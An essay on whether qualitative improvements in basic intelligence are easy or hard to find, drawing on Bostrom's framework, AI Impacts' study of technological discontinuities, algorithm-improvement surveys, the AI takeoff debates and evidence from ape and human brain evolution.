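# Are qualitative improvements in basic intelligence easy or hard to find?

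## What the question asks, and what would count as an answer

A qualitative improvement in basic intelligence is a change in design or method that makes a mind better at reasoning and learning in general. Basic intelligence doesn't include what the mind knows, how fast it runs or how many copies of it work together. The idea applies to animal brains and computer programs, though most people who debate it are concerned with artificial intelligence. They disagree about how many such improvements remain undiscovered and how much work it would take to find one.

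The answer affects how fast we should expect AI to improve. If one simple idea could make machines reason far better, a small group might find it and get far ahead of everyone else. If better reasoning comes only from thousands of minor refinements, progress should roughly track the money and people that go into research, and outsiders should be able to anticipate it.

### Knowledge, speed, copies and quality

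A chess player who wants to win more games can memorise openings, take ten hours over a move instead of one, ask a hundred players of her own strength to split the analysis, or get better at seeing which moves deserve analysis. Memorising adds knowledge, taking longer over a move amounts to thinking faster, and the helpers are in effect copies of her. Only getting better at picking out moves improves the quality of her thinking, and even that is arguable, since this skill may be little more than the memory of a great many games.

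The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary for this question. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), he argued that machines could process information faster than brains, and that people could copy them along with everything they had learned. Machines might also have better architectures and learning algorithms. Bostrom called these last two advantages "qualitative". He thought they were harder to predict than processing power and memory, and possibly more important.

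Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of greater-than-human intellect. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines the first as an intellect that does what a typical human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines the third as an intellect at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", but this leaves "qualitatively" unexplained. The book explains it by analogy with the gap between people and other animals, or between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it.

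Bostrom's scheme doesn't include knowledge as a separate form. This is a gap when judging AI progress, because a language model can improve a great deal by training on more text with no change of method.

Bostrom's other contribution is an equation, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Whether qualitative improvements are easy or hard to find is a question about recalcitrance.

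Suppose an AI system does its own research, so that optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. How fast its intelligence grows then depends on how quickly good ideas run out. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

The equation has no unit for intelligence, so recent modellers have instead tracked *A*, the efficiency with which AI systems use computation, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They treat the amount of AI labour as computation multiplied by *A*. If computation is constant, *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to the power 1 + λ − β. λ falls below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and β measures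 how much harder new ideas are to find as the easy ones are used up. If λ is larger than β, *A* grows faster than any exponential. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and writes that nobody who models it has yet modelled an intelligence explosion. A value of β estimated from efficiency gains could be a very poor measure of how hard it is to find better ways of reasoning.

### Does quality reduce to speed?

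One objection to the question is that there may be no qualitative improvements to find, because "better thinking" may just be faster thinking. A slower machine with enough memory and time can perform any computation that a faster one can.

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has the best-known version of this view. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity", and that people can extend both with whatever technology makes another mind fast. His book *The Beginning of Infinity*, as quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, adds that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that anyone can explain. It calls the idea that other minds could grasp what humans are qualitatively unable to grasp "an appeal to the supernatural".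 Deutsch does allow for one qualitative step, a jump to universality that humans have made and a true AI would have to make, but he sees no reason to expect another above it.

This argument is about what a mind could do with unlimited time and memory. Deutsch concedes in the interview that nobody could solve some travelling-salesman problems (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) within the age of the universe. Practical problems all have deadlines, so this concession covers most of what matters in practice. Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If so, the ape lacks the program, and a qualitative improvement would be a better program.

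Participants in the online discussion raised a different point, that computing something differs from understanding it. One said that, with unlimited paper and time, they could compute a value of the Ackermann function, whose outputs grow extremely fast, and still have nothing to say about the result. Another said that as a small child they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without any idea why. A defender replied that Deutsch never equated universal computation with universal explanation. That is fair, but then the proof that computers are universal no longer supports the claim about people. We also couldn't list the ideas that no human could have, if there were any.

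In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter notes that if a mind and its surroundings speed up together, its behaviour does not change. If only the mind speeds up, it gets more thinking time per observation, so its decisions should improve, perhaps up to a ceiling set by its limited information. The extra computation helps only if the decision procedure uses it well. Some procedures for well-defined search and planning problems reach the best possible answer if they can run without limit, but in realistic learning problems they tend to level off short of it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a blunter version of the point from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

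Hutter still finds it "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary" between speed and intelligence, and chess shows why. A program fast enough to search every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, so speed can in principle substitute for intelligence, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

A planner that faces 10 options at every step and can run 10<sup>12</sup> evaluations can look 12 steps ahead, because looking *d* steps ahead means evaluating 10<sup>*d*</sup> sequences. We can compare a faster planner with one whose judgment discards all but 3 options at each step.

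| Planner | Options per step | Evaluations | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 12 |
| 1,000 times faster | 10 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 15 |
| Better judgment, original speed | 3 | 10<sup>12</sup> | about 25 |
| Speed that would match the judgment | 10 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 25 |

A thousandfold gain in speed adds three steps, while judgment adds thirteen. To match that by speed alone, the planner would have to run 10<sup>13</sup> times faster, which would take about 86 years if computers doubled in speed every two years. Judgment also makes later gains in speed more useful, because the same thousandfold gain adds six steps instead of three when the planner has 3 options.

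The example overstates the benefit of judgment in two ways. It leaves out the computation that judging takes, although each evaluation could become almost two million times slower before the advantage over the original planner disappeared. It also leaves out mistakes, which are the bigger problem because a planner with poor judgment would look far ahead along the wrong line. If the planner keeps the best option 95% of the time at each step, it keeps the whole best line over 25 steps only about 28% of the time. At 99%, the figure is 78%.

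So quality reduces to speed in principle, but the speed required is unattainable in practice. The 3-option planner may not be more intelligent, though, because its judgment might be knowledge stored from millions of earlier problems. In that case, any improvement in basic intelligence lies in the method that produced such good judgment from that much practice.

### Is there anything general to improve?

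Some psychologists, including Steven Pinker, doubt that basic intelligence exists. Pinker accepts IQ tests and the general factor that statisticians extract from them, but only as a measure of differences among people. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker compares the general factor to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with good engines tend to have good suspension, but the rating does not explain how an engine works, and nobody could build a "supervehicle" by extrapolating from it. Pinker also likens "superintelligence" to "superpower". People have built machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, but they did so with separate technologies, not with a single source of powers like Superman's physiology.

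The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby goes further in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), arguing that a program which makes a mind clever about one thing makes it stupid about others, so there is no master algorithm to discover. He says evolution instead bundled together "idiot savants", programs that are each good at their own domain, such as contagion or the mechanics of objects. Tooby thinks a limitless supply of new ones remains to be built, each of which would improve intelligence only in its own domain.

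Aaronson replies to Pinker that people would recognise a superintelligence if they met one. It might exceed the mathematician John von Neumann in insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Aaronson also sees little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit, since the birth canal, the energy supply and the need to move about all restricted their size, and nothing in the ancestral environment rewarded a grasp of algebraic number theory. His best example is the computer, a single general mechanism that handles letters, music, calendars and difficult sums, although a nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked what possible benefit there was in combining them in one imaginary device. Language models have since made it harder to defend the view that intelligence is a collection of separate gadgets, because a single network now translates, writes software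 and explains tax law.

Tooby's account also requires a general component, which selects the savant to use for each problem and translates between the savants' different formats. Improving this component would raise performance everywhere without adding any new savants. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this picture of the brain as a bundle of savants with the rival "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, which traces back to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple and uniform structure.

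We can ask whether a change helped across many kinds of tasks without assuming that there is a master algorithm or a single substance called intelligence. Hutter uses a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Its formal version averages an agent's expected performance over all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, focuses on the potential to solve practical problems and shape the future. Generality then comes in degrees. Pinker and Tooby are right that somebody has to demonstrate it each time, and winning at one board game demonstrates very little of it.

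### A unit for better methods

AI researchers have one rough measure of improvement, the compute-equivalent gain. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow for the old method to match the new one.

Suppose the old method reaches a certain test score after 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the new one reaches it after 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The gain is the ratio of the two, which is 4. If the old method needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to reach a higher score and the new one needs 10<sup>25</sup>, the gain at that score is 10. The new method is then a scale-dependent improvement, because its gain is larger when more computation is used. A faster chip has a gain of exactly 1, since it performs the same operations sooner. Cleaner training data can produce a large gain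 without improving reasoning, so a fair test must give both methods the same data.

In the planning example, a gain of 10 would add only one more step. The yardstick measures savings in computation, so Ord's complaint about efficiency applies here too, and how much ability those savings produce depends on the task. The yardstick also fails in the most interesting cases, where the old method levels off below the new one's score. No amount of extra computation can then close the gap, so the gain has no finite value.

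### Simple once known, hard to find

A six-digit code is simple, but a thief who doesn't know it may need a million tries to find it. If the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, 60 tries are enough. The code is just as simple in both cases, but with the clicks the thief can tell when a guess is partly right.

The same is true of ideas in AI. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on sudden AI progress, says a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, even though it took many years of research to arrive at them. The guide could be short because the ideas are simple, but finding them also involved trying all the approaches that failed and waiting for computers big enough to test which ideas were good.

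The dates of past advances are a poor guide to how much effort each one took. The essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks that led to today's models, including neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer, the architecture of current language models, in 2017. It then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it already has. Nine years after the transformer, this gives even odds of an equally big advance within the next nine years and a 25% chance within three. The essay also points out that fields attract more researchers over time, which tends to keep the intervals constant. If ten times the effort produces the next advance after the same number of years, each advance now takes ten times as much effort, which means that what Bostrom calls recalcitrance has risen.

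### Two expectations

Some researchers expect that a few large insights remain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, puts great weight on cognitive architecture, and argued for years that a powerful AI might appear suddenly and in one place. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes says he believes in a yet-to-be-discovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and takes the human brain as proof that something of the kind can exist. He admits that such breakthroughs are rare in fields with so much profit at stake. On this view, the steady gains of recent years are weak evidence about what comes next, because progress toward a large insight gives little visible sign until the insight is complete.

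Others expect progress to come from many small improvements. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's long-time opponent, argues in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that most innovation consists of small things, and that even big ideas usually need many small matching ones before they work. He thinks intelligence is a matter of having many tools, none of them fully general. He would change his mind if he saw large single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, or important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is associated with the argument that if a much more powerful approach existed, somebody would have found it by now. The commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* prefers a stronger argument, that a crude version of any new approach will come first and people will combine it with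 what they already have, so even a deep insight will improve performance gradually. Someone who holds that view can agree with Byrnes that intelligence has a simple core and still deny that there will be a sudden jump.

### Four questions for each case

Past advances are the best evidence there is between these expectations, provided everyone asks the same things of them.

1. Did ability rise while knowledge and computation stayed the same? The cleanest answer comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one component to see how much it contributed. Evolution left no such experiments behind, so for brains the answer has to rest on comparisons between species.
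2. How large was the gain, and how general? Compute-equivalent gain helps with size where somebody has measured it. Generality depends on how many different kinds of task improved, and on whether anyone had to redesign the method for each.
3. How simple was the change once known? A few altered lines of code and a 30-page guide are both simple. A hundred interacting adjustments are not, even if each one is trivial.
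4. How much search did it take? Years, researchers, computation and failed attempts all belong in the count. People seldom publish their failures, so most estimates of this will be too low.

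## How often single ideas have produced large jumps in other technologies

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and few of the clearest ones came from a single new idea. The main evidence is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts, a small research group, kept expanding until 2020. It covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts.

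AI Impacts looked for past jumps in other technologies to help judge whether AI progress might jump. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggested examples, some by offering a bounty, and pursued those for which they could find data. They favoured trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their figures are a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump.

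They measured each jump, or discontinuity, in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the invention is a discontinuity of 95 years. A jump of at least 100 years counts as large. It also counts as robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

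By this standard, 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years. A separate tally, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 "big" jumps among 50 technologies, or 24%. Its author considers the possibility that a stricter review would confirm only a third of those, which would lower the share to 8%.

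Large, robust jumps are rare, but they accounted for about 14% of the progress in the average trend. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore about a one in a thousand chance that AI will jump next year, but about a one in seven chance that it will reach a particular level of ability through a jump. Both figures are probably too high because of how the researchers chose the trends.

### The ten clearest jumps

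Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests causes for most of the ten events.

| Event | Years of progress at once | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | over 1,000 | Unclear |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 | A technology already in use on land crossed the ocean |
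| Replacement cable, 1866 | 1,335 | New funding after the 1858 cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | Demand for a weapon to frighten Parisians |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | over 100 | Perhaps a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | New physics and huge investment |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
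| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | 140 | A new class of material |

Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor clearly depended on a new scientific idea. The bridge may have too, since its designer relied on an unconfirmed theory that longer decks need less stiffening. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought such a ship would be good to build. It never sailed with full holds.

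Transatlantic flight shows that many small improvements can look like one large one. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, aircraft were about four times as fast as the best passenger ships.

Nuclear weapons are the best example of a single idea producing a large jump in a technology. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. But the idea was far from sufficient, and the project to build the first bombs cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

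In superconductors, the new idea was to try copper oxides instead of alloys, and at first it brought only a modest gain. The accepted theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, and in 1986 two researchers found a copper oxide that reached roughly that limit. This gain was worth 26 years of progress on an uneven trend. The large jump came a year later, when a related compound superconducted above 90 kelvin. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Jumps and changes in the rate of progress seem to coincide often. By Grace's quick count, the rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump.

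Large jumps were also far more common in a product's side features than in how well it did its main job. The sixteen trends that tracked a feature, such as the size of ships, averaged two large jumps each, while the six that tracked performance at the main job had none. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they released vastly more energy per kilogram but weren't clearly a cheaper way to blow things up.

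Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that won many researchers over to deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. But a jump of a given number of years is harder to achieve in a fast-moving field. If a field improves threefold every year, an idea that brings a hundredfold gain at once equals only about four years of progress.

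### Algorithms improve in steps

Algorithms are a closer comparison for intelligence, because a better algorithm is purely a better method. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) surveyed 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. It counted a new method as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger.

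About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, but 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a new algorithm replaced one whose required computation grew exponentially with the size of the problem. Algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps, with an average of only 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm, while hardware improved smoothly over the same decades.

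The maximum subarray problem shows how large these jumps can be. The task is to find the unbroken run with the highest total in a list of numbers, such as a shop's daily profits and losses. Ulf Grenander proposed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force solution, which adds up the numbers between every possible start and end. This takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for *n* numbers.

Kadane's algorithm of 1982 goes through the list once. At each number, it keeps the larger of the number alone and the number plus the highest total of any run ending just before it. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the totals are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5. The highest is 5, from the run 4, −1, 2.

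| Method | Steps for 1,000 numbers | Steps for 1 million numbers | Time for 1 million, at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, *n*<sup>3</sup> (1977) | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> | about 32 years |
| Grenander, *n*<sup>2</sup> (by 1979) | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | about 17 minutes |
| Shamos, *n* log *n* (by 1979) | about 10<sup>4</sup> | about 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 0.02 seconds |
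| Kadane, *n* (1982) | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 0.001 seconds |

Five years of better algorithms produced a trillionfold gain for a million numbers. The Computing Community Consortium (2024), an American research body, compares this with a gain of about 30,000-fold from 30 years of better hardware. The gain from the algorithms depends on how many numbers there are, and for a thousand it is only a millionfold.

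The same effect appears across the survey, where 18% of the families improved faster than hardware on problems of size one thousand, 30% at one million, and 43% at one billion. Some of these gains are only theoretical, because a method can need fewer steps on enormous problems and still be too slow on any problem people actually have. This is why nobody uses the theoretically fastest ways to multiply matrices. Sherry and Thompson checked the families for which they could reconstruct exact step counts and found that such cases were exceptions.

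Kadane's algorithm shows that an idea simple enough to fit in a few lines of code can speed up a computation more than decades of hardware improvements. But it solves one narrow problem. A system that relies on many algorithms gains little from a trillionfold speedup in one of them, unless that one was taking up most of the time. The survey also leaves out methods that give approximate answers, including most of machine learning.

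Improvements have also become less frequent since the 1970s, when researchers found better methods for 34% of the algorithm families already known. Sherry and Thompson don't know whether the easy ideas ran out, researchers turned to approximate methods, or many algorithms reached their mathematical limit. Kadane's algorithm did reach its limit, since any method has to read every number at least once.

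### What a crowded field can miss

Christiano's reason for thinking that somebody would already have found a much better approach to AI applies to any crowded, well-funded field. Valuable technology usually takes a lot of work, and the more valuable it could be, the more people work on it. They try the easy ideas early, so the longer they have searched, the more likely it is that any further large gain will take a lot of effort.

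He expects exceptions where few people are looking. On his account, the Wright brothers had few competitors because early aeroplanes were worth so little that hardly anyone bothered to work out the details. Once aircraft became valuable, an industry formed that didn't depend on a few enthusiasts.

The AI Impacts results fit this argument, because jumps were most common in features that weren't anyone's main goal. But Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less when people try harder to improve them. Yudkowsky doubts that more money means a better search, since he thinks research often gains little from more than about 50 core people. And thousands of researchers who share assumptions may all be trying similar ideas.

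In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes offers some counterexamples to Christiano's view, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Each counts against that view only if many capable people were looking for the idea and still missed it.

Wheels and suitcases had both existed for generations before Bernard Sadow, who worked in the luggage business, patented a rolling suitcase in 1972. Department stores at first refused to stock it, and Robert Plath, an airline pilot, came up with the upright version with a long handle only in 1987. Competing luggage companies had overlooked an obvious idea, but nobody was spending much on luggage research.

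Few people were trying to invent something like Bitcoin. Cryptographers had worked on digital cash since the 1980s, and the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto combined parts that others had already published, but few banks or technology companies were looking for a currency that nobody controlled. Bitcoin was also nearly worthless at first (in 2010 someone paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas), and it became valuable over years as more people adopted it, much as Christiano would expect.

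Nuclear chain reactions are the strongest of the three examples. From 1934 some of the world's best physicists bombarded uranium with neutrons and split its atoms without realising it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence only in December 1938, more than four years later. Once physicists had this crucial fact, teams in Paris and New York took only about four months to show that splitting uranium releases the spare neutrons a chain reaction needs. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because these were small teams with modest budgets and AI research today is far larger.

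None of these cases shows a well-funded, crowded field missing a simple and powerful idea for long. Byrnes has a better example in the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So a proof existed that mathematicians had not found sooner, even with fame and money on offer. But earlier mathematicians had no such AI, and finding a proof doesn't show that it is simple.

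### The "one algorithm" argument

Intelligence might be an exception to the base rate if it depends on one simple algorithm. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) included this among the arguments for sudden progress that she invited readers to improve. She found none of them very compelling, but suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her.

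AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* outlines the following argument. People might discover something simple in very few steps, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a large gain. Intelligence may be simple, since evolution found it fairly quickly, and the mental moves needed to play Go may be nearly enough for many other intellectual tasks. If researchers haven't found the algorithm yet, AI could improve suddenly when they do. If deep learning already is that algorithm, the main remaining step is to run it on bigger computers, which would probably bring steadier progress.

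AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare, so the odds remain low even if simple inventions are unusually likely to cause jumps. Someone could answer that nobody has ever invented anything as simple and valuable as this, but they would need a strong reason to think that intelligence is so unusual. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling given such a reason and evidence that very simple inventions do tend to cause jumps. It also mentions AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games, as a possible jump it had not investigated.

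Algorithms like Kadane's provide some of that evidence, but only for narrow problems. To support the argument, a simple idea would have to improve performance on many kinds of problem at once.

Base rates ignore how each technology works, so they can't establish whether there is an idea that would produce a large jump in intelligence. In 1930, the history of explosives would have made a thousandfold improvement look extremely unlikely, but a physicist who knew how much energy an atomic nucleus holds would have had good reason to disagree. Direct evidence about brains and learning algorithms could likewise outweigh the base rate for intelligence. Without such evidence, a large jump is unlikely in any given year, but not unlikely enough to rule out.

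## From apes to humans

People who expect sudden jumps in AI most often point to human evolution. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago, so they have been separate for about 1% of the time that animals have had nervous systems. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts. Yet humans have built cities and gone to the Moon, while chimpanzees' tools are mostly sticks and stones. If a modest change to the brain made such a difference, a modest change to an AI system might do the same.

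*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each atom that splits causes, on average, slightly less than one more to split, the reaction dies out. A little more uranium raises that average to slightly above one, and the reaction grows. But nobody knows which change took our ancestors past the threshold, so nobody can tell how close today's AI systems are to a similar threshold.

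Several things changed at once in our ancestors. A bigger brain mostly adds computation, and culture mostly adds knowledge. Human evolution is therefore evidence that qualitative improvements are easy to find only to the extent that the human advantage came from a better way of reasoning or learning.

### Bigger brains or better algorithms?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks most of the difference between apes and humans lay in the algorithms. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly under strong pressure. Humans would probably have evolved much faster, he argues, if it had been enough to quadruple the brain of *Australopithecus*, an upright ape that lived in Africa about three million years ago.

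Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total in humans. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, or extra neurons added little thinking, the best use of the saved energy would be outside the brain, perhaps in a stronger immune system, and brains would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made each additional neuron more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. He concludes that the returns on larger brains were not falling steeply, and that large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware.

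The conclusion about hardware is fairly safe, since brains grew only three- or fourfold. The inference about algorithms is weaker, because brains can also grow when energy becomes easier to get. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. Humans have about 58 billion more neurons than chimpanzees, so they need roughly 350 extra kilocalories a day. That much extra energy is hard to get from raw plants but much easier to get by cooking. If cooking supplied the energy for the growth, fossil skulls would look the same even if the algorithms had never improved. The difficulty of getting enough food would also explain why brains took so long to grow.

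### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. Human brains have about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, she and her colleagues report that the human brain fits every scaling rule they had found for primates. It has the expected weight for a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected share of its neurons are in the cortex, the folded outer layer. The introduction to MIRI's *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014) describes the human brain as ordinary in its cellular composition and remarkable only for its enormous number of neurons.

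Having more neurons in total doesn't necessarily make an animal more intelligent. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times as many as a human has. But 97.5% of these were in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, and fewer than 6 billion were in the cortex, compared with about 16 billion in humans. Even the number of cortical neurons can't fully explain human intelligence, because Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion of them.

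*Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* estimates that humans have only about twice as many neurons in the cortex as other great apes. The cortex has the same layers in both, with the same kinds of cell in similar proportions, so evolution seems to have added more of the same modules. This may have required only a small change, because the cells that produce neurons first multiply by splitting in two, and one extra round of splitting would double their number.

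So the anatomy looks more like a bigger computer than a better program. Neuron counts can't settle this, because two brains with equal numbers of neurons could learn in different ways. But more capacity alone could have been enough. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that humans became unique through a general increase in how much information they can process and share among memory, attention and learning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of how greater capacity could look like a difference in kind. To recognise the pattern ABAB, an animal has to remember at least four items. An animal that can remember only three will never see the pattern, however long it practises, but it could if it were able to remember one more.

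### Genes that only humans have

Some of the genes behind the larger cortex are now known. ARHGAP11B appeared about five million years ago, when a copying error in our ancestors' DNA duplicated part of an older gene. In 2015 Wieland Huttner's laboratory in Dresden switched it on in mouse embryos. The pool of cells that produce neurons grew, and in some embryos the normally smooth cortex began to fold.

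Huttner's group and Japanese colleagues later put the gene into marmosets, which are small monkeys, and reported in 2020 that the fetuses had a larger and more folded cortex. They ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how the gene would affect a marmoset's thinking. In 2021 the Dresden researchers found that mice with the gene kept their larger cortex into adulthood and had more flexible memories in behavioural tests.

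The NOTCH2NL genes are human-specific relatives of a gene that helps control whether a cell keeps dividing or matures. Two teams found in 2018 that these genes keep neural stem cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. When researchers deleted the genes from human brain tissue grown in a dish, the cells matured earlier than normal. People with missing or extra copies of the surrounding stretch of chromosome often have unusually small or large heads.

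More recent experiments suggest that many such changes worked together. Nesil Eşiyok and colleagues reported in 2025 that NOTCH2NLB, one of these genes, enlarges the pool of dividing cells, while another human-specific gene, NBPF14, shifts them towards a type that produces many neurons. That year, Debra Silver's laboratory at Duke University gave mice the human version of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that controls the activity of a growth gene, and the mice grew a larger cortex with more neurons. The laboratory traced the extra activity to four mutations that humans have and chimpanzees lack.

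Each of these changes is simple and makes a brain somewhat bigger, but none has come close to turning one species' mind into another's. A mouse with more neurons also has more computation, so these changes don't show that a better design was involved. The only direct evidence about thinking comes from a few memory tests on mice.

### The same tests for apes and toddlers

Adult humans have spent decades absorbing other people's knowledge, so comparing them with apes reveals little about the brain they were born with. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call et al., 2007) therefore compared apes with children aged two and a half, who could talk but hadn't been to school. 105 German children, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia did the same 16 kinds of task, which took each participant three to five hours over several days.

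Ten of the tasks involved objects, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task. If humans had instead evolved special skills for learning from each other, the children should have led only on the social tasks.

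| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Remembering where a reward is | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Fetching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
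| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The averages fit the idea of special social skills very well, but they depend heavily on two of the tasks. The first, fetching a reward with a stick, was a single trial that required dexterity, and toddlers are clumsy. On the other three tasks about causes, which only required working out where to reach or which tool to choose, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. The second was copying, a social task with just three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

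So the children may also have been better at reasoning about causes they couldn't see, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. Other people's thoughts are hidden causes too, so one broader ability might explain the children's lead on both kinds of task. The researchers suggest that this ability evolved for understanding people and was later applied to objects. If so, a social skill became a more general improvement in reasoning.

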